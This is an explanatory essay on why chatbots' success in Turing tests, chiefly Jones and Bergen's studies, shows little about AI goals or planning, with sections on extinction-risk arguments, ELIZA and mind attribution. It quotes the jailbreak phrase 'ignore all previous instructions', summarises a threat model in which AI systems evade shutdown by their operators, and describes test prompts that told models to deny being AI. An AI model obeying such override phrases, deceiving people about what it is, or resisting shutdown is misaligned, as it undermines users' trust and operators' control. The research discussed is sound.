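# Why passing for human in conversation says little about an AI's agency, goals or planning

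## The Turing test, the case for extinction risk, and the terms used

The Turing test is a text conversation in which a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950, and it became the best-known measure of machine intelligence. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now pass it in short conversations. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported that after five-minute conversations, judges picked one model as the human more often than they picked the actual human. By June 2026, Rao (2026) had explained the news to readers of the magazine The Week in *AI has passed the Turing test*.

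A judge who mistakes a chatbot for a person has learned little about whether it wants anything or can plan, though it is easy to imagine that a machine that talks like a person also wants things the way a person does. This matters because the best-known argument that AI could wipe out humanity depends far more on machines that pursue goals and plan than on machines that chat.

### Turing's imitation game

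Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question of whether machines can think, but almost immediately replaced it with a game. He wrote that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, an opinion poll could settle it, which he thought absurd. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

Turing's original game has three players. An interrogator sends questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight, and tries to tell from their typed answers which is which. The woman tries to help the interrogator, while the man tries to mislead and may describe a woman's haircut if asked about his hair. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later versions mostly dropped the question of gender. In the usual three-party form, a judge chats with a person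 and a machine at the same time, knowing that one of each is present, and picks the human, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

The two-party form has a single hidden player. Turing mentioned it in passing in 1950, when he described the game without its second player as a *viva voce*, an oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He returned to it in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), where a jury questions one hidden player at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. According to Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, Turing saw that jurors in this version could answer "machine" every time, without thinking, for fear of looking foolish. Three-party judges compare a machine with a human in every game, but two-party judges have nobody to compare the player with,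 so the share of them who call a machine human means little unless one also knows how often they judge a human to be human.

Turing also forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of naming the right player after five minutes, and several later accounts treat this as the pass mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the forecast from the test, since anyone running the game can change the time limit and the percentage. Turing was more cautious on the radio. According to Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with "no questions barred". A machine that passes after five minutes has therefore passed only one fairly easy version of the test.

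Scholars still dispute what Turing thought passing the test would show. He said he did not want to define thinking, and Proudfoot reads him as offering a sufficient condition for it, so a machine that does well can think, but one that does badly might think too. Philosophers have explained his change of question in three ways. Behaviourists hold that thinking is just behaving as if you think. Others take success as evidence that the machine imitates, or even duplicates, the relevant features of a thinking brain. On Proudfoot's own "response-dependence" account, a machine thinks if the people who play the game with it react to it as a thinker. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, regards the game as a thought experiment that Turing never meant anyone to stage with human players.

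None of these accounts is about what a machine wants. The response-dependence account shows this most clearly. Perhaps whether a machine thinks depends partly on its audience, but whether it would block an attempt to switch it off plainly does not.

Turing also deliberately kept physical action out of the game. He wanted to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones, so the players only type. They may boast about their strength or heroism, but "the interrogator cannot demand practical demonstrations". He also assumed that the machine's best strategy would be to answer as a man naturally would, and he chose not to examine the theory of the game. An earlier version came closer to testing planning. As Proudfoot describes, Turing wrote in 1948 about an experiment in which the judge plays chess against a hidden person and a hidden program. The famous version replaced chess with conversation.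 In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says of the modern test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness."

### What a large language model does when it answers

PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* gives the usual short description of an LLM as a model that learns the statistical patterns of human language in order to predict the next word. More precisely, the model takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which may be a whole word or part of one. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so a forty-word reply takes at least forty runs.

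When a judge types "how was your weekend", the software gives the network a persona prompt (written instructions about which human character to play and in what style), followed by the conversation so far and the judge's question. If the character is a bored student, the network might assign the first word of the reply a 20 per cent probability of being "pretty", 15 per cent of being "ok" and almost none of being "splendid". If the software draws "pretty", it runs the network again and might draw "boring" next. The reply describes a weekend that never happened. Jones and Bergen produced their models' replies in this way, from a prompt and the chat history. The network computes nothing while the judge reads the answer and types another question.

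The probabilities come from training. Developers run the network on a very large amount of text, compare its predictions with the word that actually came next, and adjust its internal numbers to make that word slightly more probable. Most developers then train it further to follow instructions or complete tasks, often with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores highly. This later stage matters when discussing goals because the score no longer has to depend on matching what a person wrote.

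The phrase "it just predicts the next word" describes a network's task but not how the network does it. Given the record of a chess game, a network could predict the next move from which moves usually follow which. It could also work out something about the position on the board, which would help it more in games that nobody has played before. Experiments are needed to find out which of these a particular network does. Developers can also connect an LLM to other software, so that some of its text runs as commands, for example to search a website or edit a file. The network still produces one token after another, but its output now changes things outside the conversation.

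### Agency, goals and planning

The argument about danger depends on three terms. A *goal* is an outcome that a system tends to bring about even when something gets in the way, because its behaviour changes in response. *Agency* is the capacity to act on an environment in pursuit of goals, adjusting the action when circumstances change. *Planning* is choosing actions by predicting the results of possible sequences of actions. None of these definitions requires consciousness or feeling, so saying that a system "wants" something here means only that it has a goal.

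A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a goal in this thin sense. If someone opens a window, it keeps the heating on longer. It also has a little agency, since it acts on the room and corrects for changes. If an electrician cuts the wire to the boiler, the thermostat loses that agency but keeps its setting. It does not plan. It compares two temperatures and flips a switch, so it will never warm the house at noon to prepare for a cold night in the forecast.

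A chess program plans. It considers its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own answers to those replies, then picks the move that leads to the best positions it can find. Its goal is to win, and if the opponent makes a surprising reply, it looks for another way to do so. But its agency is limited to the game, since it can only move pieces and would keep playing whatever happened around it. It also can't hold a conversation, so planning evidently doesn't require that ability.

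A novelist might write a villain who plans to poison an heir. Nobody is in danger, because the villain can't buy real poison and the novelist's own goals, such as finishing the book by spring, don't include murder. But if the scheme would work in real life, the novelist has used a real ability to plan in pursuit of a goal that only the character has.

Like a novelist, an LLM with a persona prompt writes lines for a character. If it writes "i just want to go home lol", the judge learns what the character wants. The chat doesn't directly show whether the network has any goal of its own or worked anything out in advance.

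### The case for extinction risk

The worry about extinction reached a wide public on 30 May 2023 through a one-sentence statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no reasons, and the organisers deliberately kept it short. In their preamble, which appears in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might open up discussion.

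The reasons have to come from a longer argument, which usually makes four claims: developers build AI systems that are better than people at most of what it takes to get things done in the world, those systems pursue goals, the goals differ from ours, and people cannot stop the systems from acting on them.

Humanity dies out by this route only if all four claims hold. The risk is therefore the probability that developers build such systems, times the probability that the systems pursue goals if built, and so on. Someone who puts each step at 70 per cent, given the steps before it, gets a risk of about 24 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), while someone who puts each at 30 per cent gets about 0.8 per cent. Their estimates differ by a factor of about thirty, although neither person finds any single claim certain or absurd. News about AI should change the estimate only if it makes at least one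 of the claims more or less likely.

Each claim depends on a different property. Capability, in this argument, means what a system can bring about, and some theorists measure it as optimization power, which is how small a target the system can hit among the possible outcomes. The claim that the systems pursue goals requires agency as well as goals, since a system that cannot act on a goal cannot pursue it, like a thermostat with its wire cut. Planning matters most to the claim that people cannot stop them. A system that never works out consequences cannot anticipate that its operators will try to switch it off, let alone get around them.

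Every step of the argument can be doubted. Developers might build systems that only answer questions. Training might produce goals close enough to ours, or operators might notice trouble early and shut the system down. Defenders reply that companies have good commercial reasons to build systems that carry out long tasks unaided. They add that even a goal that isn't hostile can be dangerous, because having more resources and not being turned off would help a system achieve almost any goal.

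There are other routes to catastrophe. In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, mentioned malicious use and misinformation as well as disempowerment. A person can use an obedient AI to do harm even if the AI has no goals of its own, and machines that pass for people could help a fraudster. The four-claim argument, however, is about systems that act on goals their makers did not intend.

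### Two inferences from a passed test

One might infer from a machine's passing the Turing test that the danger of human extinction is near. The association between thinking machines and danger is old. Among the objections to thinking machines, Turing listed the feeling that the consequences would be too dreadful, which he thought called for consolation more than refutation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the fear that thinking machines might supplant or dominate people, but leaves open whether there is any good reason to take it seriously. Fiction strengthened the association. In a passage from *2001: A Space Odyssey* that Gonçalves quotes, the narrator says that the ship's computer, HAL, "could pass the Turing test with ease", and HAL goes on to kill most of the crew.

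CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from an AI centre at the University of Cambridge, says that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. It describes an article in the journal *Science* which argues that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still influences discussion of superintelligence. Anyone who infers that a machine is dangerous because it passed the test must assume either that human-like conversation comes from a human-like mind, with goals and plans, or that a machine this good at conversation must be nearly as good at everything else.

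The opposite inference, that a system is harmless because it only imitates talk, starts from a sound point but does not follow. Gonçalves accepts that current models pass, but adds that their growing intelligence does not make them capable of conscious impersonation and deception. A pass does not show that a model has goals either, but a test can miss something that is there. Turing granted a similar point about thinking when he wrote that a machine might do something that deserves the name but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection "a very strong one". Planning could be just as hard to spot in small talk. The inference holds only if the system can do nothing but imitate talk, both in the test and outside it, and a judge who spends five minutes asking about someone's weekend cannot check that.

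## What the Turing tests of chatbots measured

The best evidence that chatbots can pass for people comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version of a 2025 preprint with an added experiment. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, convinced judges that it was human in nearly three out of four games. Without two short paragraphs of advice in its instructions, it convinced them in just over one in three. That difference matters more for questions about goals and planning than the higher success rate does.

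### How the games worked

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most people played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the hidden human. The judge had two chats open side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and wrote the first message in each. They then took turns sending messages of up to 300 characters. After five minutes, or sooner if ready, the judge decided which one was human, rated their confidence and typed a reason.

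The researchers analysed 1,023 games. The median conversation had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes, so a typical judge sent each player about four messages and got about four back. Instant replies would have given the machine away, so the software described in Jones and Bergen's preprint delayed each reply by one second, plus about 0.3 seconds for each character in it, a little time for reading the judge's message, and a random pause to imitate thinking.

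Jones and Bergen tested four programs. They expected GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B to do best. For comparison, they included the older OpenAI model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules.

### What the researchers told the models

Every language model, even those without a persona, got instructions that gave it a clear goal and a fair amount of help. The shorter version, for models without a persona, stated that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and added, "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." It also contained the rules of the game, a description of the chat window, several months of news and some practical tips. For example, the model was supposed to keep most messages under 30 characters, make an educated guess if the judge asked about the weather, and never admit to being an AI.

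The persona prompt added instructions to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who liked video games and internet culture and didn't know much about the world. The model also had to leave out apostrophes and final full stops, use a little slang, and usually answer in fewer than five words. The prompt described the character as someone who doesn't "really try very hard to convince the other person". A model that followed these instructions would have given a typical judge about twenty words to judge by.

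To choose this prompt, Jones and Bergen tried five prompts and seven models on visitors to their website, then kept the prompt and the two models that did best.

### The win rates

The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. The last column comes from a later experiment, in which 205 people from Prolific played 396 games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so this experiment used GPT-5 instead.

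| Machine | Students, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

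Judges who guessed or paid no attention would give any machine a win rate of about 50 per cent, so that figure is hard to interpret alone. To rule this out, Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, and counted a model as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50 per cent while ELIZA's was. Judges in both groups identified ELIZA often enough to show that they were not just guessing.

By this standard, both models passed with the persona prompt. Students and online workers both picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person, but only the online workers did so with LLaMa. Without the persona, online workers could not reliably tell either model from a person, but students could.

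The 15-minute games gave judges much more evidence, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. Both models still passed, though GPT-5's lead over the real people was only just statistically significant and LLaMa's was not.

### Knowing the goal and knowing the means

Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 36 per cent of the time without the persona prompt and 73 per cent of the time with it. The network was the same in both cases, and so were the goal, news and practical tips it was given. The increase came only from the character and style guide that the persona prompt added.

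Without them, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. It was ahead by 42 to 27 per cent among online workers and by 28 to 18 among students, but with only 60 to 76 games behind each figure, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, this is a poor result against a program about sixty years old, given that GPT-4.5 had been told what it was supposed to achieve.

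Bergen's explanation, in UC San Diego's account of the study, is that the models can appear human but may not have as much of "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". That second ability is close to planning. To decide to write four words, drop the apostrophes and plead ignorance, a model with the goal of convincing a judge would have to predict how judges react to different ways of writing. GPT-4.5 wrote in that style when Jones and Bergen asked it to, but it didn't arrive at the style by itself.

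The researchers wrote several prompts, tested which ones fooled people and kept the best. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, describe developing an earlier persona in much the same way, by reading the transcripts and verdicts from a trial run and revising the prompt. Trying something, checking whether it worked and changing it if it didn't is a clear example of pursuing a goal, and in these studies the researchers did this.

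In the preprint, Jones and Bergen considered the objection that the credit for passing might belong to whoever wrote the prompt, and called this "a distinction without a difference". They argued that ELIZA's few successes also depend on the people who programmed it, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way with no prompt. They added that the models' flexibility may consist largely in how easily a prompt can change their behaviour. The journal version omits the phrase but keeps the conclusion. It also calls the models' failure to pass without a persona "nevertheless significant", because it suggests that even very capable models cannot easily infer which behaviour will seem human.

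Their reply works for their own question, which was whether a chatbot can pass for human. A fraudster who copies the prompt will get a chatbot that convincingly imitates a teenager, no matter who wrote the prompt. But if the question is whether the network can find its own means to an end, it matters a great deal whether the network or the person who wrote the prompt found those means.

The results don't show that GPT-4.5 could not plan, though. The human players were also trying to convince the judge, but they had no style guide, and they lost to GPT-4.5 with its persona in almost three games out of four. Nobody would infer from those losses that psychology students can't plan. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as the model if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old. The researchers found the winning style only by testing, so it evidently wasn't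 obvious to anyone in advance.

GPT-4.5 also had no chance to do the same, because it worked from its instructions and the current conversation and could not learn from one game what to change in the next. Its training may also have got in the way, since developers train chatbots to be polite and thorough, nearly the opposite of the persona. Jones and Bergen did not run the 15-minute games without the persona, so their results don't show whether GPT-5 would have needed the advice. The comparison shows that one model from early 2025 did not work out a good disguise from the goal and some tips, and that a model can pass without working one out.

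### What the judges asked

Jones and Bergen used GPT-4o to sort the judges' questions into categories. In earlier work, its labels had matched those of human raters about as well as the raters' labels matched each other. One game could fall into several categories. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games, asking about the other player's day, job or home. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half the games. They asked outright whether the player was human in 19 per cent, and asked about things like the weather or the chat window in 13 per cent.

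Only 12 per cent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing's imagined questions about chess and arithmetic did. That figure includes questions about the news. A player could get through most of these conversations without solving any problem, let alone one that took several steps.

The judges who did best typed something strange, such as random letters, or used a "jailbreak", which is a message meant to make a model drop its instructions ("ignore all previous instructions"). Few judges tried either. These tricks might work because they take the model outside ordinary conversation, or the people who thought of them may have been better judges. Asking about the weather or human experience worked worst. People have written a lot about being in love or feeling the wind on their face, so a model trained on their writing has many examples to draw on.

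The judges' reasons were mostly about manner. They mentioned style, such as typos and slang, in 27 per cent of cases, and the flow of the conversation in 23 per cent. Many could only report a feeling. Judges were most often right when they cited how directly a player handled questions or what a player didn't know. One judge picked the human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Although ignorance might have exposed a machine in 1950, by 2025 a machine had to hide how much it knew, and the persona prompt included instructions to do so.

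Judges' confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. In Jones and Bergen's preprint, more confident judges were more often right about ELIZA but more often wrong about GPT-4.5 with its persona. Judges who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate than the others.

### Why a machine can seem more human than a person

Jones and Bergen suggest that the Turing test is a test of humanlikeness, and not a direct test of intelligence. The results from their comparison machines support this. GPT-4o can write working programs and summarise a legal contract, while ELIZA can do little except turn a person's words back into questions. Yet they had almost the same win rate, so the judges weren't responding to how much each machine could do.

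A judge compares each player with their own ideas of what people and AI are like. This explains how a machine can win more than half the time, which would make no sense if the test measured humanlikeness directly. GPT-4.5 fitted the judges' idea of a person better than most of the actual people did. Several judges chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

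If judges could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would pick it as the human half the time. A win rate of 73 per cent means that they noticed some difference and mistook it for a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human. One could therefore say that GPT-4.5 failed to be indistinguishable from people. Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem, so if two humans played each other, one of them might well win most of the time.

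A much larger study distinguishes seeming human from both ability and actual resemblance to humans. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) compared 636 people with 37 AI systems on six tasks: three involving language (describing pictures, associating words and conversing) and three involving vision. The team then ran 72,191 tests in which a judge decided whether an answer came from a human or a machine. The manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, reports that the systems that scored best on standard measures of picture description were often not the best at passing for human. For instance, GIT wrote better captions than BLIP, but BLIP fooled more judges.

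The same team trained a simple statistical program to do the judging. In the conversation task, human judges found an older chatbot, Blenderbot, the hardest to detect. They took conversations between two copies of it for human 67 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for real conversations between people. The program, however, detected Blenderbot most easily. Blenderbot's sentences must have differed from human ones in some regular way that people don't notice or don't care about. A machine can therefore pass without closely matching how people write, as long as it gets right the things that judges look for.

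### Tests with different results

In their 2024 study, Jones and Bergen used the two-party form of the test, with one hidden player. Each of the 500 participants played one five-minute game. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 50 per cent, ELIZA 22 per cent and real humans 67 per cent. GPT-4 passed in the sense that judges were no better than chance at identifying it. But they called real people human significantly more often, so they could tell the difference to some extent.

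Results without that human comparison are harder to interpret. In October 2026 the video company Tavus announced that 26 of 54 people had mistaken its new model for a real person in a one-minute video call, up from 2.4 per cent for its previous system. That is a large improvement, but *首次通过“视频图灵测试”,新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* (张, 2026) does not report how often people on the same kind of call recognised a real person.

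The clearest contrary result comes from Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, a revised account of an experiment they first reported in 2025. They tried to follow Turing's description as closely as possible. The judge sat in a separate room at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with one laptop for each hidden player and no time limit, and finished by sticking a note reading "HUMAN" or "COMPUTER" on each laptop. The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4.5. Judges identified it correctly in 36 of 37 games.

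Temtsin and colleagues also staged Turing's original game with a man and a woman. Judges judged correctly in only 16 of 37 games, or 43 per cent. This gave them the benchmark that Turing's wording suggests, and GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of it. They conclude that claims about models passing the test are premature.

In one project, Zhang and colleagues found both near-chance and perfect accuracy among judges. In their main conversation task, judges read finished conversations and recognised humans as human 66 per cent of the time and machines as machines 47 per cent of the time. That is an average of about 57 per cent, where 50 is chance. The team then built a phone app for live games in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 at once, and judges were right every time.

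### How length, judges and prompts could explain the gap

Temtsin and colleagues mainly suspect the time limit. Five minutes shared between two chats leaves little time for difficult questions, and their own judges took about 12 minutes in the median game. The 15-minute games weaken this explanation, because GPT-5 and LLaMa passed those too. Temtsin and colleagues reply that the models passed by a smaller margin than before, and they wonder whether even longer games would remove it. The fair comparison for LLaMa is with the online workers in the shorter games, and its win rate fell from 65 per cent there to 56 per cent in the longer ones. The extra time might have caused the drop, or it might be chance.

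Their own data don't settle whether time matters either. They found no significant link between how long a game lasted and whether the judge was right. Only four games finished within five minutes, and the judges were right in all four, so the short games did not help the machine pass. But this is only weak evidence that time doesn't matter, because judges could stop when they liked and would naturally stop early when the answer was obvious.

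Judges probably do somewhat better with more time. After the judges' perfect score against GPT-3.5, Zhang and colleagues ran 188 more live trials using a version of Meta's Llama 3 without its safeguards. Judges made mistakes against this model, but they got better at spotting it as conversations grew longer.

The results also depend on who the judges are. In the five-minute games, every machine did worse against students than against online workers. The students asked more questions about logic and maths, but they were more accurate with almost every kind of question. Jones and Bergen think the students may have benefited from talking to others on the same campus, whom they could ask about slang or places to eat lunch. The judges and human players in New Zealand also came from one university. The evidence on expertise is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that 33 AI experts recognised machine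 answers more often than other people did, whereas Jones and Bergen found no benefit from knowing about language models.

Whether the judge takes part in the conversation also matters. Someone who reads a finished conversation can use only what the speakers happened to discuss. In the live games of Zhang and colleagues, judges chose the topics and could set traps. They asked about family and age, and sometimes asked questions that made GPT-3.5 refuse to answer and mention that it was an AI.

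The prompts may account for most of the gap. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to act as a student and make grammatical mistakes, but also to answer in formal language of up to two sentences. Jones and Bergen's successful persona prompt asked for nearly the opposite. When they gave GPT-4o no persona, judges identified it as an AI in 79 per cent of games, even in five-minute conversations. In a two-party test with a persona, judges took the same model for a human 77 per cent of the time. The two formats are not directly comparable, but the format alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

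Temtsin and colleagues are suspicious of such personas and compare the one in the 2024 study to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot whose makers presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Its promoters said it passed the test at an event marking sixty years since Turing's death. Judges may forgive odd answers from a boy writing in a foreign language and short ones from a bored teenager. Jones and Bergen reply that such tricks can't fully explain success in a three-party game, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person answering the same judge. This is a good reply to the charge that the judges were merely gullible, but it is less convincing about what they could have learned, since a character who says little and claims to know little gives them hardly anything to test.

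The studies also used different models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo are older than GPT-4.5, so some of the disagreement may reflect progress. Separating that from the effect of the prompt would require untimed laboratory games with a recent model, both with and without the casual persona, and none of these studies ran them.

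## Why people see intentions in fluent text

ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot that still fooled some of Jones and Bergen's judges, is simple enough that a reader can follow every step from a user's sentence to its reply. None of those steps involves understanding, yet some users felt understood, so that impression must have come largely from the users.

### How ELIZA produced a reply

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program in the early 1960s. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains that the program works from a script, which lists keywords and the rules for each. His best-known script imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who keeps patients talking by turning their remarks back to them.

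In the sample conversation Weizenbaum published, a young woman types, "My mother takes care of me." ELIZA goes through the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in its script. It replaces "my" with "your" and "me" with "you", which gives "your mother takes care of you". In the script, "my" is also a keyword with its own rules, and "mother" is labeled as a family word.

A sentence can contain several keywords, so each keyword has a rank. In the woman's sentence about her mother's care, ELIZA had only "my" to choose from. Just before that, she had typed, "Perhaps I could learn to get along with my mother." "Perhaps" and "I" also have rules, but their rank is 0 and that of "my" is 2, so ELIZA used the rules for "my".

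ELIZA then tries the patterns listed under "my". The first matches any sentence that has "your" somewhere before a family word, and splits off whatever follows the family word, here "takes care of you". The pattern has four replies, which ELIZA uses in turn to avoid repeating itself. It used "Tell me more about your family" for the previous sentence, so it now adds the split-off words to the next reply, "Who else in your family", and prints "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU".

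A rule produced that question, though it sounds as if it came from someone who was listening. If the woman had typed "My mother is a teapot", the same rule would have produced "Who else in your family is a teapot?"

The conversation ends with what looks like insight. The woman says that her father is afraid of everybody, and when ELIZA's prompt is to say what else comes to mind about him, she types only "Bullies." ELIZA then prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. A therapist who asked this would have remembered the boyfriend and suspected a link. ELIZA printed it because "bullies" isn't in the script. When it finds no keyword, it sometimes prints a stored reply made from an earlier sentence containing "my", and the reply about the boyfriend was the oldest one stored.

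Lane, Hay and colleagues got an original version of ELIZA running again in December 2024, after one of them and an MIT archivist had found the code among Weizenbaum's papers (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025). It reproduced the published conversation except in two places, where this version lacked a feature that the 1966 article describes.

### What ELIZA's users added

Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies, "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. The bored teenager in Jones and Bergen's persona prompt has the same advantage. Weizenbaum noted that people credit their conversational partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning, and that all this is "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

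Weizenbaum's most famous example is his secretary. She had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew that it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (David Berry, Eliza Archaeology project, 2024) compares his accounts of her. By 1976 Weizenbaum had concluded that even very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Others later gave the name "ELIZA effect" to people's tendency to credit a simple text program with understanding, feelings or intentions.

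Weizenbaum's secretary may have wanted privacy with ELIZA because she was about to type something personal and her boss was reading it, so the story doesn't show that she thought the program understood her. People hide their diaries without thinking that the diaries understand them. Weizenbaum also reported in 1966 that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. That is closer to a delusion, but he gave no numbers, though he seems to have wanted some. Jeff Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for research into conversations between people and machines, and never meant to invent the chatbot.

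### How readily people credit chatbots with minds

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults to rate how far ChatGPT has conscious experiences, from 1 (clearly not) to 100 (clearly so). About 57 per cent chose a number above 1, but that includes anyone who answered 2, and the median answer was 6.

The same people also rated ChatGPT on twenty specific capacities. They gave it an average of 59 out of 100 for intelligence, a group that included planning, deciding and reasoning, but only 12 for experience, a group that included fear, happiness and resentment. So they found it much easier to believe that ChatGPT plans than that it feels. The list didn't include wanting things, so the ratings don't show whether people think ChatGPT plans for purposes of its own.

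Participants answered forty questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and after each answer they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice. When it differed from their own, they switched to it 58 per cent of the time. People who rated ChatGPT's intelligence more highly switched more often, while those who credited it with more feeling switched slightly less. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was no better than people's own guesses, so taking it didn't improve their scores.

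Other surveys have looked at what makes a chatbot seem conscious. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) describes one with more than 3,000 participants in seventy countries. About a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. Expressions of sympathy mattered less to them than behaviour that seemed to adapt, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question. A survey described in *AI models as consciousness attributors* found that emotional language and a chatbot's comments on its own thinking swayed people more than how much it seemed to know. The same cue could make a chatbot seem more conscious to one person and less so to another.

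Developers can easily produce all of these cues. For example, they can make a chatbot ask unprompted questions by instructing it to. Shevlin argues that people increasingly see minds in chatbots largely because of such design choices, and not only because users are confused or models have improved.

Survey answers may also overstate what people sincerely believe. Shevlin compares some users to readers of a novel, who follow a character's motives without thinking the character exists. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a woman who had talked to a chatbot for a month said, "It has a mind of its own." The researchers point out that people can know engineers built a chatbot and still treat it as a companion. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) notes that nobody has yet systematically sorted out the states of mind behind such remarks.

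### Whether fluent text shows understanding

Sceptics about chatbots argue that fluent text doesn't show that a program understands what it writes. They also argue that it doesn't show that the program is trying to achieve anything, a separate claim that is easy to confuse with the first.

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding *e* means working out *i*. If someone says "Open the window!", *i* involves an actual window. A model trained only on text is given a huge number of expressions but never the *i* that goes with any of them, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how the two are related.

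"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) gives the example of two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

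As long as A only wants to chat about her day, the octopus does well. When she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can still get by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so its answer is useless.

Bender and Koller expected a program without understanding to manage small talk, because the listener makes sense of what it says. They were therefore not predicting that chatbots would fail the kind of test that Jones and Bergen ran, where judges made small talk in most games. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, similarly write that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". They call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it stitches together bits of language according to how likely they are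 to occur together, without reference to meaning.

Bender and Koller's prediction about emergencies has held up less well. When they asked GPT-2, a 2019 model, how to handle a bear attack using only sticks, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice. Either they learned something in training about how words relate to bears and sticks, or giving useful advice never required that knowledge. Both possibilities are problems for the original argument. A sceptic can reply that people have written a lot about bear attacks, so the model only has to rearrange their advice. That may be true for bears, but it is less convincing for a newly invented catapult, which nobody has written about.

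Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained only to predict text, a narrower scope than people often assume. Many current models also train on images or on whether they completed a task. In *Stochastic Parrots* (2026), Bender writes that she has never said that "AI is a stochastic parrot". The phrase describes language models when people use them to produce text.

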